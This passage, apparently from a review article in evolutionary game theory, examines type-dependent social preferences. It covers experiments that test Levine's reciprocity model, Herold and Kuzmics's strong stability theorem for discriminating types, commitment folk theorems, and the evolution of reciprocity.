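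A later experiment supports the same conclusion. Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013), in *Reciprocity as an individual difference*, asked 148 people to choose one of four ways to divide money between themselves and an anonymous person. The last column shows the result of applying Levine's fitted weights to the same choice.

| Self | Other | Chosen by | Implied by Levine's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
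| 85 | 15 | 4.1% | 20% |
| 100 | 50 | 16.9% | 80% |
| 85 | 85 | 73.6% | 0% |
| 50 | 100 | 5.4% | 0% |

A person must put a weight of at least 0.43 on the other's payoff to prefer the equal division to the selfish one. We would expect some difference from Levine's estimates, which describe experienced players in the last rounds of a bargaining game, because these people made a single decision. But a gap this large suggests that the fitted coefficients do not apply when nobody has provoked anybody.

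In Rotemberg's alternative, concern also depends on the other person's character, but it changes in a single step instead of gradually. People are mildly altruistic by default. Each person expects a minimum level of altruism from others and assumes they meet it until their actions prove otherwise. She then becomes angry and would pay up to a dollar to cost the offender a dollar. Responders can therefore reject greedy demands fiercely even though they wish strangers no harm.

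This account needs an extra assumption to fit the data. A proposer who offers an even split is sure to get half the money. If a less generous offer would earn him less than that on average, a risk-neutral proposer would make it only out of spite, and every responder would reject an offer that revealed spite. So an offer of nothing, if anyone makes it, must be accepted at least half the time, but one summary of earlier studies puts the rate at about a third. Rotemberg therefore assumes that proposers enjoy small gambles, and most of the acceptance rates then fit. Rotemberg acknowledges that the evidence for this taste is mixed, because participants seek small risks in some experiments and avoid them in others.

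### Do people respond to intentions?

The central idea may be right even if the numbers are wrong. If people care about character, they should respond differently to the same outcome depending on what it reveals about the person responsible.

Charness and Levine (2004), in *The Road to Hell*, tested this with 244 students in the roles of firms and workers. (David I. Levine is a different economist from David K. Levine, who developed the model.) A firm chose to pay either $4 or $8, and a coin toss then raised or lowered the worker's wage by $2. A worker could thus get $6 from a stingy firm after a lucky toss or from a generous firm after an unlucky one. The worker could then spend $1 to raise or lower the firm's money by $4, or do nothing.

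In the first version of the experiment, the stingy firm had more money left than the generous one, which might itself have affected the response. In the second version, both firms had $8 left.

| How the worker came to get $6 | Punished the firm | Rewarded the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1: low wage, good luck | 19% | 10% |
| Version 1: high wage, bad luck | 3% | 39% |
| Version 2: low wage, good luck | 40% | 2% |
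| Version 2: high wage, bad luck | 9% | 14% |

Workers clearly responded to what the firm had tried to do, even when both sides' payoffs were identical. This is consistent with the general form of Levine's utility function, since a high wage suggests an altruistic firm, but not with his estimates. Punishment is worthwhile for any worker who puts a weight below −0.25 on the firm's payoff, and Levine's spiteful players put a weight of −0.53 even on the payoff of a known altruist. A fifth of the workers should therefore have punished firms that chose the high wage, but only 2% did in the first version and 7% in the second.

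Luck also mattered in the second version, where 58% of workers rewarded a high wage when the coin toss had raised it further at the firm's expense, compared with 14% when the toss had lowered it. A coin toss gives no information about the firm's character, and the trade-off of $1 for $4 was the same in both cases, so players in Levine's model would have behaved identically. People also seem to care about how much each person ends up with.

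*Testing theories of fairness* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2008) compared how people respond to deliberate and random actions. Two players started with 12 points each. Player A could take up to 6 points from player B, or give B up to 6, which the experimenters tripled. B could then give points to A, or spend her own points to destroy three of A's for each one spent. In one version A chose the move, and in the other a dice roll determined it, with probabilities taken from earlier human play.

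When A deliberately took 6 points, B's response reduced A's points by 8.09 on average, compared with 1.43 when dice chose the same move. When A deliberately gave 6 points, A got 6.55 back on average, compared with 1.39 when dice chose. All the B players whose opponents chose their own moves rewarded or punished at least some of them, while 30% of those whose opponents' moves were chosen by dice never did either.

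Falk and colleagues note that models like Levine's predict the main difference, because B learns nothing about A from a roll of the dice. But they add that these models fail to explain why 18% of the players facing dice rewarded good rolls and punished bad ones, even though these players had no reason to change their opinion of A. Levine's limits on the coefficients also keep B's weight on A's payoff below 1. Since B loses one point for every point A gets back, the model predicts that B will never return any, yet 61% of players returned points after a deliberate gift.

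Neither experiment distinguishes Levine's account from Rabin's, because a firm that pays badly reveals its character and mistreats the worker in the same act. A test that separates the two must have people respond to someone who has done nothing to them. Rotemberg cites such experiments by Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in which people who had watched someone make a stingy offer to a third person were willing to pay to reduce the stingy person's earnings. Rabin's formula gives a bystander no motive to do this, whereas in Levine's model the offer lowers everyone's opinion of the person who made it. Fehr and Fischbacher suggested that the bystanders punished because they disliked inequality. Rotemberg doubts this and expects that bystanders would still punish even if they were richer.

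A person's concern for someone can also depend on who that someone is, even before he has done anything. Ackermann and colleagues describe a 1966 study by Jack Sawyer in which people divided money very differently depending on whether the recipient was a friend, a stranger or an antagonist. Ackermann and colleagues propose measuring reciprocity as the change in a person's concern for another once she learns something about him.

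The evidence thus supports the idea that preferences depend on the opponent's type much more than it supports Levine's particular formula or estimates. Levine did not try to explain why people are altruistic or spiteful, and left the search for evolutionary causes to later research. Herold and Kuzmics studied this question in a general form, letting a player's utilities depend on the opponent's type in any way.

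## Which pure outcomes last when preferences can depend on the opponent's type

Preferences that depend on other people's preferences can contradict one another. Herold and Kuzmics give the example of a spiteful player who meets an altruist. Her utility is +1 if his is negative and −1 otherwise. His is +1 if hers is positive and, we can assume, −1 otherwise. If her utility is +1, then his is +1, so hers must be −1. If hers is −1, then his is −1, so hers must be +1. No pair of utilities satisfies both definitions, so the players' preferences are not well defined.

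Weighted sums of utilities avoid this problem as long as the weights lie between −1 and 1. But Herold and Kuzmics wanted to allow every kind of dependence, so they needed a way to write preferences that never produces a contradiction.

### Types as labels

They start with a set of labels, one for each type. A single function

u(own type, other's type, own action, other's action)

then assigns a number to every combination. The function takes labels and actions as inputs and never another player's utility, so no choice of numbers can be inconsistent. A spiteful type is still possible, but her spite has to concern something already fixed, such as her opponent's material payoff. If the opponent's label makes no difference to the number, the preference is outcome-based. Levine's players fit the scheme as well, with the coefficient a as their label.

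A type can even care whether the opponent shares her type. For example, type K might prefer to cooperate with K and defect against everyone else. K is just the label of a row in a table, so we can identify a K without first knowing how he treats other Ks, and the definition is not circular.

Names raise a different problem. Suppose there are two such types, K and L, each of which cooperates only with its own kind. Without the names, we would describe both the same way, as people who cooperate only with others like themselves. It is then unclear whether K and L have different preferences or only different names.

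Gul and Pesendorfer (2016), in *Interdependent preference models as a theory of intentions*, address this with a canonical type space, a master list of types. Each type consists of a personality and a set of observable characteristics, so an accent or a style of dress could separate K from L. They also give a condition under which a modeller's own collection of types is equivalent to part of the master list. Herold and Kuzmics show in a longer version of their paper that the types in their model can meet this condition. An observer could then identify each type by asking a sequence of questions about how that person would treat others.

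### A stricter test

Herold and Kuzmics use a much more demanding test than Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) did, and they call it strong stability. An outcome is strongly stable if some population passes all of the following:

1. Everyone in it has the same preference type.
2. Those preferences allow only one equilibrium when the type meets itself, and it produces the outcome in question.
3. After any sufficiently small group of entrants arrives, an equilibrium exists, and every equilibrium stays close to the old pattern of play.
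4. In every one of these equilibria, the incumbents earn strictly more than each type of entrant.

The entrants can be of several types at once, and a single limit on their share must work for all possible entrants. The incumbents fail even if they tie with the entrants, unlike in Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's test. Every strongly stable outcome is also stable in the earlier sense, so proving that many outcomes are strongly stable is a stronger result than proving that they are stable.

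Herold and Kuzmics's main theorem applies to every strategy y, pure or mixed, for which π(y, y) is strictly greater than the minmax value. For each such y, there is a type that makes "everyone plays y" strongly stable for every level of observability p from some p̄ below 1 up to 1. The result holds for any set of possible preferences that contains this type.

### The type that defends an outcome

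For a pure outcome in which everyone plays an action a, the defending type is simple. Rescale the material payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Her utility from playing x against an opponent who plays b is then:

- against her own type, 1 if x = a and 0 if not;
- against any other type, 1 − π(b, x), where π(b, x) is the opponent's material payoff.

Herold and Kuzmics call a player fully discriminating if she wants to play *a* with her own type, whatever the other player does, and wants players of any other type to earn as little as possible.

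To see why entrants cannot beat her, suppose first that players always see each other's types. When an entrant plays a strategy τ against an incumbent, she responds with whatever leaves him worst off, so he gets the minimum of π(τ, σ) over all her strategies σ. The minmax value is by definition the largest that this minimum can be, so in any equilibrium he earns at most the minmax value from her, whatever his preferences. Incumbents still earn π(a, a) from each other.

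Spite can be expensive, but incumbents seldom have to pay for it, because they seldom meet an entrant. Write V for π(a, a), m for the minmax value, and H and L for the highest and lowest material payoffs in the game. If entrants make up a share ε of the population, then incumbents average at least (1 − ε)V + εL, and no type of entrant averages more than (1 − ε)m + εH. The incumbents are ahead whenever

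ε < (V − m) / (V − m + H − L).

The right side is positive exactly when V exceeds m, which is the condition in the theorem.

Mistakes in recognition change the calculation only a little. An incumbent who does not see her opponent's type plays a, because he is almost certainly one of her own kind. An entrant she fails to recognise can therefore earn up to D, the best payoff against a. His average from incumbents is then at most pm + (1 − p)D. For mutual cooperation in the running prisoner's dilemma, this is p + 3.5(1 − p), which is below 3 when p exceeds 0.2. Observability can therefore be "high enough" when incumbents recognise strangers only somewhat more than a fifth of the time.

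When y is a mixed strategy, the defending type needs different preferences towards her own type. With two actions, she wants to do the opposite of her opponent, and her threshold makes the two players indifferent exactly when both play y. With more actions, her preferences arrange the actions in a cycle, where each is the best reply to the one before it. Herold and Kuzmics prove that y is then the only symmetric equilibrium. Any equilibrium between two players of the same type must be symmetric, because a type's strategy depends only on the opponent's type.

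### The running examples

The table applies these results to the four symmetric pure outcomes, assuming everyone sees everyone's type. The incumbents are certain to stay ahead if the share of entrants is below the value in the last column.

| Everyone plays | Payoff | Minmax value | Stable if all preferences are outcome-based | Strongly stable if preferences can depend on type | Safe share of entrants |
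|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention A | 3 | 1.2 | Yes | Yes | 37.5% |
| Convention B | 2 | 1.2 | No | Yes | 21% |
| Cooperate | 3 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 36% |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | No | No | None |

The larger set of preferences matters most for convention B. When all preferences were outcome-based, indifferent entrants could invade it with a secret handshake. The fully discriminating incumbents play A against a stranger who plays B, and B against one who always plays A, so he gets nothing either way. His best option is to play A with probability 2/5, which earns him 1.2 whatever the incumbent does. A material maximiser ends up playing this mix, because he wants to match the incumbent's action and she wants to avoid matching his. Entrants still earn 3 from one another, but while they are rare, that cannot make up for earning at most 1.2 from nearly everyone they meet.

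This also lowers the incumbents' payoffs. An incumbent who meets an entrant committed to A could earn 3 by playing A, but she plays B and both earn 0. If every entrant were committed to A, the incumbents' average would fall from 2 to 2 − 2ε, while the entrants would average 3ε.

Players with K preferences sustain mutual cooperation by cooperating with each other and defecting against everyone else. Defecting always hurts the opponent in this game, so a K player only needs to know whether her opponent is also K. A non-K opponent earns 1 against her if he defects and 0 if he cooperates. K supports cooperation more robustly than AB1, the only class of outcome-based preferences that could sustain it. K players strictly prefer to cooperate with each other, so they continue to do so despite small changes in their preferences or occasional mistakes by their partners.

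A stable outcome no longer has to be efficient either. If the lone defector's payoff is 7, mutual cooperation is slightly inefficient, but a population of Ks still sustains it because each player's payoff of 3 exceeds the minmax value of 1.

Mutual defection pays the minmax value, so the theorem does not apply to it, but a direct calculation shows that it is not stable. Suppose everyone defects, whatever the mix of types, and a small share ε of Ks enters. The Ks defect against the incumbents and earn at least 1 from each of them, even if the incumbents treat them differently, because defecting is the worst an incumbent can do to anyone. They earn 3 from each other, so they average at least 1 + 2ε. The incumbents earn 1 from each other and at most 1 from a K, so they average at most 1. The Ks therefore earn more at every population share.

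This argument works because incumbents cannot gain from an entrant who defects. In other games, an entrant who plays safe may give the incumbents a high payoff, so an outcome whose payoff is exactly the minmax value needs checking case by case.

Mutual defection fails, but outcomes very close to it can be strongly stable. A population whose members cooperate with each other one time in a hundred earns about 1.015 and is strongly stable, given the right discriminating preferences. But Ks who enter as more than about 0.75% of the population earn more than the incumbents. "Stable" here means safe against a sufficiently small group of entrants, and for outcomes just above the minmax value that group has to be very small.

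No pure outcome with a payoff below the minmax value lasts. Players who maximise their own material payoff can always secure the minmax value, so a few of them entering the population do better than incumbents who earn less than that from each other.

### How outcome-based types drift away

Outcome-based types can never be strongly stable when preferences can depend on the opponent's type. For any such type, there is another with the same preferences towards everyone now present but different preferences towards some third type that has not yet appeared. The two behave the same and earn the same, and strong stability does not allow ties. On its own this objection is weak, since a newcomer who behaves the same as the incumbents does no immediate damage.

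Herold and Kuzmics show how it can lead to damage later. Take AB1 players who all cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose some newcomers have the same preferences towards AB1 players and each other, but want a type called X to earn as much as possible. While there are no Xs, this difference has no effect, and chance alone decides whether the newcomers' share rises or falls. Suppose it rises until they have replaced the AB1 players. If a few Xs then arrive, they defect while the newcomers cooperate with them. The Xs earn 3.5 from each of these encounters, whereas the newcomers earn 3 from one another, so the Xs spread.

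The same path exists in every game where the highest payoff anyone can get exceeds the efficient payoff. This condition covers every game whose efficient outcome is not an equilibrium in material payoffs. It excludes the two-convention game, where nobody can earn more than 3.

Drift has no direction, so the argument describes what can happen but not how soon. The drift also has to go a long way, because if some AB1 players are left when the Xs arrive, they defend themselves better than the admirers do and can regain lost ground. The fully discriminating types do not face this danger. They treat even a near-copy of themselves as a stranger and hold it to the minmax value, so the near-copy never gets the equal payoff it would need to spread by drift.

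### Commitment devices

Game theorists had already found a similar range of outcomes in games that the same players repeat indefinitely. Patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above their minmax values in these games, because they can punish each other later. This result is called a folk theorem because it was widely known in the field before anyone published it. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, obtain the same payoffs in a game that two players play only once, by letting each player commit in advance to a way of responding to the other's commitment.

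Commitments of this kind can be as circular as preferences. Suppose two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices keeps both promises. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who commits to match the opponent's action and one who commits to do the opposite cannot both succeed. Kalai and colleagues avoid the contradiction by making each commitment device respond to the other player's device rather than to the action it produces. A newspaper could accept a promise to match any posted price, because the posted price is part of the other shop's advertisement. Herold and Kuzmics modelled their labels on this idea.

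In a divorce, for example, each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else. Each can also choose an action without hiring a lawyer. With the payoffs of the running dilemma, two spouses with flexible lawyers get 3 each. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer, or to none, gets at most 1, so it is an equilibrium for both to hire flexible lawyers. The flexible lawyer behaves as K does.

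Kalai and colleagues prove that every finite two-player game has a set of commitment devices whose equilibria yield all feasible payoffs that give each player at least the minmax value. Players can always choose not to commit. Some of these payoffs require the players to randomize jointly. In one of their games, two players who fight get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. To average 5 each, they must take turns or toss a coin to decide who fights. The devices implement the coin toss by having each player submit a number between 0 and 1 and using the fractional part of the sum to decide. If one player's number is uniformly random, the other cannot influence the result.

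Herold and Kuzmics's populations cannot do this, because two players of the same type choose independently from the same strategy. If each relinquishes with probability x, their average payoff is 2 + 6x − 8x², which is at most 3.125. Herold and Kuzmics note that their theorem extends to asymmetric outcomes if players can also condition on their position in the game. The player in one position could then fight while the other relinquishes, and players who spent half their time in each position would average 5.

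The two theorems also differ on the minmax value itself. Kalai and colleagues include it. Two spouses with tough lawyers, for example, are in equilibrium because neither can gain by changing lawyers alone. In the other theorem, a population of defectors has to withstand entrants who sometimes meet each other, and the Ks get their advantage from those meetings.

Later work extends the commitment theorem to players with private information. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) characterises the payoffs these players can reach. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that disclose a player's information only if the other player's device meets some condition. The players in this second paper are computer agents that can inspect each other.

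### Whether the theorem allows too much

Herold and Kuzmics concede that when preferences are visible, their approach has "almost no predictive power" about outcomes, because almost any behaviour can last. They still regard this as informative. If discrimination can stabilise very different ways of playing the same game, then separate societies may settle into different customs and keep them, including customs that leave everyone worse off. The approach does predict that people's preferences will lead them to treat their own kind differently from others.

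Even the result that rules out mutual defection depends on people playing only one game. Herold and Kuzmics also consider people who play several games and always know which one they are in. Then only the average payoff across games has to exceed the average minmax value. Suppose people play the prisoner's dilemma half the time and the two-convention game the other half. A population that defects in the dilemma and plays A in the other game averages 2, while incumbents can hold strangers to an average of 1.1, so mutual defection is now part of a strongly stable pattern. The Ks' small gains in the dilemma no longer help them, because the incumbents also punish them in the two-convention game.

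Letting people choose their partners can narrow the predictions. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* uses the same kind of type-dependent utility and studies a "parochial efficient" type, who gets satisfaction only from partners of her own type and, with them, wants the highest joint payoff. Two such people in inefficient matches can leave and pair up with each other, so they always earn at least as much on average as any competing type, even when types are hidden. They discriminate too, but by avoiding outsiders, and the inefficient customs that random matching allows do not survive among them.

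The fully discriminating type may also be more hostile than anyone really is. Herold and Kuzmics reply that bias against outsiders is an "unfortunate, yet common, human trait", and that such extreme hostility is unnecessary. It is enough that strangers earn less from incumbents than incumbents earn from each other. In a population on convention B, incumbents who played A with strangers a tenth of the time and B otherwise would hold strangers to 1.8. Laboratory evidence fits this milder version better. Most participants in Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy's experiment chose an equal division, which people who wanted every stranger to have as little as possible would not do. However, the participants may have regarded each other as their own kind.

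### What incumbents have to recognise

The theorem depends on incumbents recognizing newcomers whose preferences differ from theirs. This seems harder when preferences depend on the opponent's type, because an observer would need to know a person's best reply to each action against each type of opponent. With outcome-based preferences, it is enough to know her best reply to each action. Herold and Kuzmics answer that people would have reason to lie about their preferences in either case, so observability has to mean that people with different preferences look, smell or otherwise seem different, not that one can ask them. Any two types are then as easy to tell apart as in Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model.

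That reply shows that the assumption is no stronger than before, but the theorem now depends on it more heavily. A type K′ might cooperate with K and K′ and defect against every other type now present, but be disposed to cooperate with a type that does not exist yet. Nothing K′ has done distinguishes her from a K, yet the theorem requires every K to notice the difference and defect against her. If the Ks cannot, K′ earns the same as they do and can become more common through drift, and the type she favours can later exploit her.

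Other work on type-dependent preferences counts types as different only when their behaviour can reveal it. Bergemann, Morris and Takahashi, in *Interdependent Preferences and Strategic Distinguishability*, require a strategic situation in which the two types are certain to act differently in equilibrium. In an early draft (2009), they point out that Gul and Pesendorfer's types are much finer, because they include how a person would feel about opponents she considers impossible. The difference between K and K′ is of this kind as long as nobody expects the favoured type to appear.

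Incumbents do not always need to distinguish types so finely. In the prisoner's dilemma, as Herold and Kuzmics note, a K only has to know that her opponent is not a K, since she defects against all outsiders. In the two-convention game, she also has to predict which side a stranger will choose so that she can choose the other.

Deliberate imitation is a more serious threat than honest resemblance. The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, quoted by Heller and Mohlin, object that "we cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible", because the signs that reveal people's feelings also evolve. If the Ks always mistake a defector for one of their own, he earns 3.5 from each of them, and their willingness to punish strangers doesn't stop him.

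## Fixed and type-dependent concern compared

In Bester and Güth's model, a player puts the same weight on another player's payoff whether that player is altruistic or selfish, while in Levine's model, a player puts more weight on an altruist's payoff than on a selfish person's.

| | Fixed weight (Bester and Güth) | Type-dependent weight (Levine) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility depends on | Both players' payoffs | Both payoffs and both players' coefficients |
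| Players know | Each other's weights | Their own coefficient and how common each one is |
| Purpose | To find which weights selection favours | To explain choices in experiments |
| Concern for a selfish entrant | The same as for anyone else | Less than for an altruist |
| Pure outcomes that last in the running games | Convention A; mutual cooperation only at a weight of 1/6 | The same, but if λ is 1, any coefficient of at least 1/6 sustains cooperation |

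The last row comes from applying both formulas to the two running games, which neither Bester and Güth nor Levine did. It assumes that players see each other's coefficients, that everyone in the population starts with the same coefficient, and that entrants differ from the population only in their coefficient.

Players in Levine's model normally have to guess their opponents' types, but Levine describes an experiment, suggested by a referee, that would bring the two models closer. People would first decide how much to give in a dictator game, then play an ultimatum game against someone who had been told what they gave. If the theory is right, people who gave little should get low offers.

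### Selfish and nearly selfish entrants

Altruists with a fixed weight of 0.5 always cooperate in the running dilemma, because any weight above 0.4 makes a player cooperate even with a defector. A selfish entrant earns 3.5 from each of them, while they earn 3 from each other, so his type spreads.

Suppose instead that everyone has a coefficient of 0.5 in Levine's formula, with λ at 0.45, the value Levine settled on. They put a weight of 0.5 on each other's payoffs and cooperate as before. But they put a weight of only 0.5/1.45, or 0.345, on the payoff of an entrant with a coefficient of 0, and at that weight they match his action. His weight on their payoffs is 0.155, since even a player Levine calls selfish cares a little about a known altruist. This is slightly less than the 1/6 he would need to cooperate with a cooperator, so he defects, they defect in reply, and he earns 1.

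A slightly less selfish entrant can do much better.

| Entrant's coefficient | Incumbent's weight on him | His weight on the incumbent | What he can earn from her in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.155 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.351 | 0.169 | 1, 3 or 3.38 |
| 0.06 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 1, 3 or 3.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.376 | 0.224 | 1, 3 or 2.74 |
| 0.30 | 0.438 | 0.362 | 3 |

With a coefficient of 0.02, the entrant's weight on the incumbent is just above 1/6, so both are now matching players. They can both defect, both cooperate, or play a mixed equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, the entrant cooperates 18% of the time, which is enough to keep the incumbent indifferent because she cares about him a good deal. He cares about her so little that she has to cooperate 99% of the time to keep him indifferent. He earns 3.38 and she earns 0.55.

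Two such entrants defect against each other and earn 1 each, but entrants still earn more on average than incumbents, whatever the entrants' share of the population. If that share is ε, entrants average 3.38(1 − ε) + ε and incumbents average 3(1 − ε) + 0.55ε. Any entrant with a coefficient between about 0.017 and 0.066 can invade in this way.

This invasion is fragile because it depends on the mixed equilibrium. If the incumbent became slightly more likely to cooperate, the entrant would want to cooperate for certain, and if the incumbent became slightly less likely to cooperate, both would end up defecting. In either case the entrants would average less than the incumbents. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's test still counts the mixed equilibrium, so the population is unstable by their definition. But people who adjust their behaviour by trial and error might never stay at that equilibrium long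 enough for the entrants to spread.

The doubt does not arise in a prisoner's dilemma where the lone defector's payoff is 5 instead of 3.5. In this game, a player cooperates with a defector if his weight on the other's payoff is above 1/4, but with a cooperator only if it is above 2/3. Suppose an entrant has a coefficient of 0 and everyone else has a coefficient of 0.7, which is enough for them to cooperate with each other. The entrant's weight on the others is 0.217, so he always defects. Their weight on him is 0.483, so their best reply is to cooperate. This is the only equilibrium, and the entrant earns 5 from each of the others while they earn 3 from each other.

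### Why the weight changes too slowly

The incumbents in the running dilemma notice that the entrant is less generous than they are, but they don't react strongly enough. When their opponent's coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.02, the weight they put on his payoff falls only from 0.5 to 0.351. They would defect whatever he did if that weight were below 1/6, but this would require his coefficient to be below −0.57.

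The most dangerous entrant is the one whose weight on the incumbents is exactly 1/6. If the incumbents' coefficient is a, their weight on him works out as

(1 − λ)a + λ/6,

an average of their own coefficient and 1/6. Whenever a is above 1/6 and λ is below 1, this average is above 1/6 too. The incumbent is then readier to cooperate with him than he is with her, and the difference is what he lives on. With a = 0.5, an entrant can earn up to 3.5 from an incumbent if λ is 0, up to 3.41 if λ is 0.45, and up to 3.08 if λ is 0.9.

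The advantage disappears at λ = 1, because both players' coefficients then count equally and the two always put the same weight on each other. They have the same threshold, and even in a mixed equilibrium they cooperate equally often and earn the same payoff, at most 3. The advantage also disappears if the incumbents' coefficient is exactly 1/6. When they play each other, they are then AB1 players, the only class of outcome-based preferences that can sustain cooperation here.

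Cooperation at λ = 1 depends on Levine's assumption that λ is the same for everyone. Suppose the incumbents have a coefficient of 0.5 and a λ of 1, and an entrant has a coefficient of 0.17 and a λ of 0. The incumbents put a weight of 0.335 on the entrant, the entrant puts 0.17 on them, and the entrant gets 3.33 in the mixed equilibrium. Even if everyone has a λ of 1, this does not rule out defection when the lone defector's payoff is 5. Two players with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 then put a weight of 0.5 on each other, and it is an equilibrium for the first to cooperate while the second defects and gets 5.

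Players who strictly prefer to cooperate with each other are safe from every kind of entrant only if their concern drops abruptly when the opponent is not one of them, as it does for Herold and Kuzmics's discriminating types. If concern fades gradually, some entrants will resemble the incumbents closely enough that the incumbents treat them well, but won't fully reciprocate.

### The other pure outcomes

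Levine's weights stay above −1, so all players in the two-convention game want to match, just as selfish players do. Convention A therefore lasts, but convention B does not, because entrants with any coefficient different from the incumbents' can use the secret handshake to displace it.

Mutual defection is also unstable. If selfish players are defecting and λ is 0.45, entrants with a coefficient of 0.2 put a weight of 0.138 on the selfish players' payoffs and defect against them, but put 0.2 on each other's payoffs and can cooperate. So although Levine's players care about character, nearly the same pure outcomes survive as with fixed weights. Herold and Kuzmics prove that suitable type-dependent preferences can hold a population at convention B, but Levine's are never hostile enough to do this.

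The population that Levine fitted to the experiments would not last in the running dilemma either if people could see each other's coefficients. Altruists, who make up 28% of that population, put a weight of 0.29 on each other and can cooperate, but no other pair does. The altruists therefore average 1 + 2 × 0.28 = 1.56 while everyone else earns 1, so the altruists' share grows. This doesn't count against the estimates, which describe anonymous bargaining among people whose preferences had already formed.

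### Reciprocity under selection

Sethi and Somanathan (2001), in *Preference evolution and reciprocity*, took up the evolutionary question that Levine had left open. They changed the formula first. As Noeske (2011), in *A Dynamic Model of Reciprocity with Asymmetric Equilibrium Payoffs*, gives it, player i puts on player j's payoff a weight of

[aᵢ + λ(aⱼ − aᵢ)] / (1 + λ),

where the coefficients are at least 0 and below 1, and λ can be any number from 0 upwards. Levine has λaⱼ where this formula has λ(aⱼ − aᵢ), so what matters now is how the opponent's generosity compares with the player's own.

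The change allows an altruist to be hostile to a selfish person, which, as Noeske points out, is impossible in Levine's model. The weight on someone with a coefficient of 0 is aᵢ(1 − λ)/(1 + λ), which is negative once λ exceeds 1. The weight on someone with the player's own coefficient is aᵢ/(1 + λ), which is always positive for an altruist. When λ is 3, for example, an altruist wishes others well if their coefficient is more than two thirds of her own, and ill if it is less. Greater reciprocity (a higher λ) increases the hostility towards selfish people but also shrinks the goodwill towards one's own kind towards zero.

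Sethi and Somanathan show that such reciprocators can invade a population of materialists (players who maximise their own material payoff) in a class of aggregative games that includes the shared fishery. The result holds whether people meet at random or tend to meet their own kind. An earlier version, *Preference Evolution and Reciprocity* (Sethi and Somanathan, 1999), also finds that reciprocators make the population less efficient while rare and more efficient once widespread.

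Bester and Güth's game with k = −1/2 and m = 1, a small-scale version of Alger's lake, shows how this can happen. The numbers here come from Bester and Güth's payoff formula, not from Sethi and Somanathan. Reciprocators with a coefficient of 0.4 and a λ of 3 put a weight of −0.2 on materialists' payoffs and 0.1 on each other's. The table compares them with people who apply one of these weights to everyone.

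| Type | Earns against a materialist | Earns with its own kind | A materialist earns against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materialist | 0.1600 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| Plain spite, weight −0.2 | 0.1607 | 0.1563 | 0.1558 |
| Plain altruism, weight 0.1 | 0.1594 | 0.1615 | 0.1622 |
| Reciprocator | 0.1607 | 0.1615 | 0.1558 |

A rare type that meets others at random can invade a population of materialists if the first number in its row is above 0.1600. Spiteful and reciprocal types meet this condition, unlike altruists. Once a type is common, it resists materialists if it earns more with its own kind than a materialist earns against it. Spiteful and reciprocal types also resist materialists, but altruists do not, because a materialist earns 0.1622 against them, more than they earn with each other.

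Unlike reciprocity, though, spite leaves everyone with lower payoffs than the materialists had. When a reciprocator meets a materialist, the two average 0.1582, less than two materialists would. When reciprocators meet each other, they earn 0.1615. Sethi and Somanathan describe this pattern and take it to suggest that reciprocity can also persist under group selection, in which groups with higher payoffs expand at the expense of others.

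Reciprocity's advantage over plain altruism and spite is clearest when matching isn't random. Let r be the probability that a rare entrant meets someone of his own type. In this example, spiteful entrants stop gaining once r exceeds about 15%, because they do badly against each other, and altruists start to gain only when r exceeds about 30%. Reciprocators earn more than 0.16 in both kinds of meeting, so they can invade at any value of r. Sethi and Somanathan reach the same general conclusion, that the survival of reciprocity depends less on the details of the selection process than the survival of altruism or spite does.

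Whether type-dependent concern survives still depends on the game. In Bester and Güth's game with k = 1/2, where a player does more when the other does more, these reciprocators earn 0.440 against a materialist, while materialists earn 0.444 with each other. Hostility to materialists now lowers the reciprocators' payoff on balance, and a few reciprocators matched at random in a materialist population would die out. But materialists could not invade a population of reciprocators, who earn 0.452 with each other, because a materialist who enters gets only 0.433. Each type can keep the other out, so which one prevails depends on which was there first.

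Noeske asks a related question but holds each person's altruism or spite fixed and lets selection act only on λ. Noeske treats reciprocity as a cultural norm, which can change by imitation or education, while underlying altruism changes more slowly, through genes. In the long run, players show positive concern for each other when actions are strategic complements and negative concern when they are substitutes, as in Bester and Güth's model and its extensions. Selection on λ can therefore lead naturally spiteful people to act kindly and naturally altruistic people to act spitefully.

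Noeske also finds a threshold for a player's own altruism. If she is below it, her reciprocity is stronger when her opponent is less altruistic, and if she is above it, her reciprocity is stronger when he is more altruistic. This makes sense if selection determines the total weight and reciprocity makes up the difference between that total and her own altruism. Suppose, in a simplified formula, that the weight is the player's own coefficient plus λ times her opponent's, where λ is the strength of her reciprocity, and that the stable weight is 1/3. To reach that weight, a player with a coefficient of 0.1 needs a λ of 0.47 if her opponent's coefficient is 0.5, and 0.58 if it is 0.4.

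### When reciprocators compete with each other

Reciprocators compete more easily against materialists, who can do nothing to earn anyone's goodwill, than against other reciprocators. According to Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, a wide variety of reciprocal types pass Sethi and Somanathan's test, but the two economists conjectured that fewer would survive in competition with each other. Danielson tested this in a variety of games using agent-based models, which simulate each individual in a population.

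The simulations confirmed that reciprocity is necessary for the best cooperative outcomes but does not guarantee them. In some runs the agents raced to what Danielson calls the "moral high ground", while in others their preferences cycled unstably. When Danielson modelled the mechanisms of reciprocity explicitly, hierarchies formed in which some cooperators exploited others.

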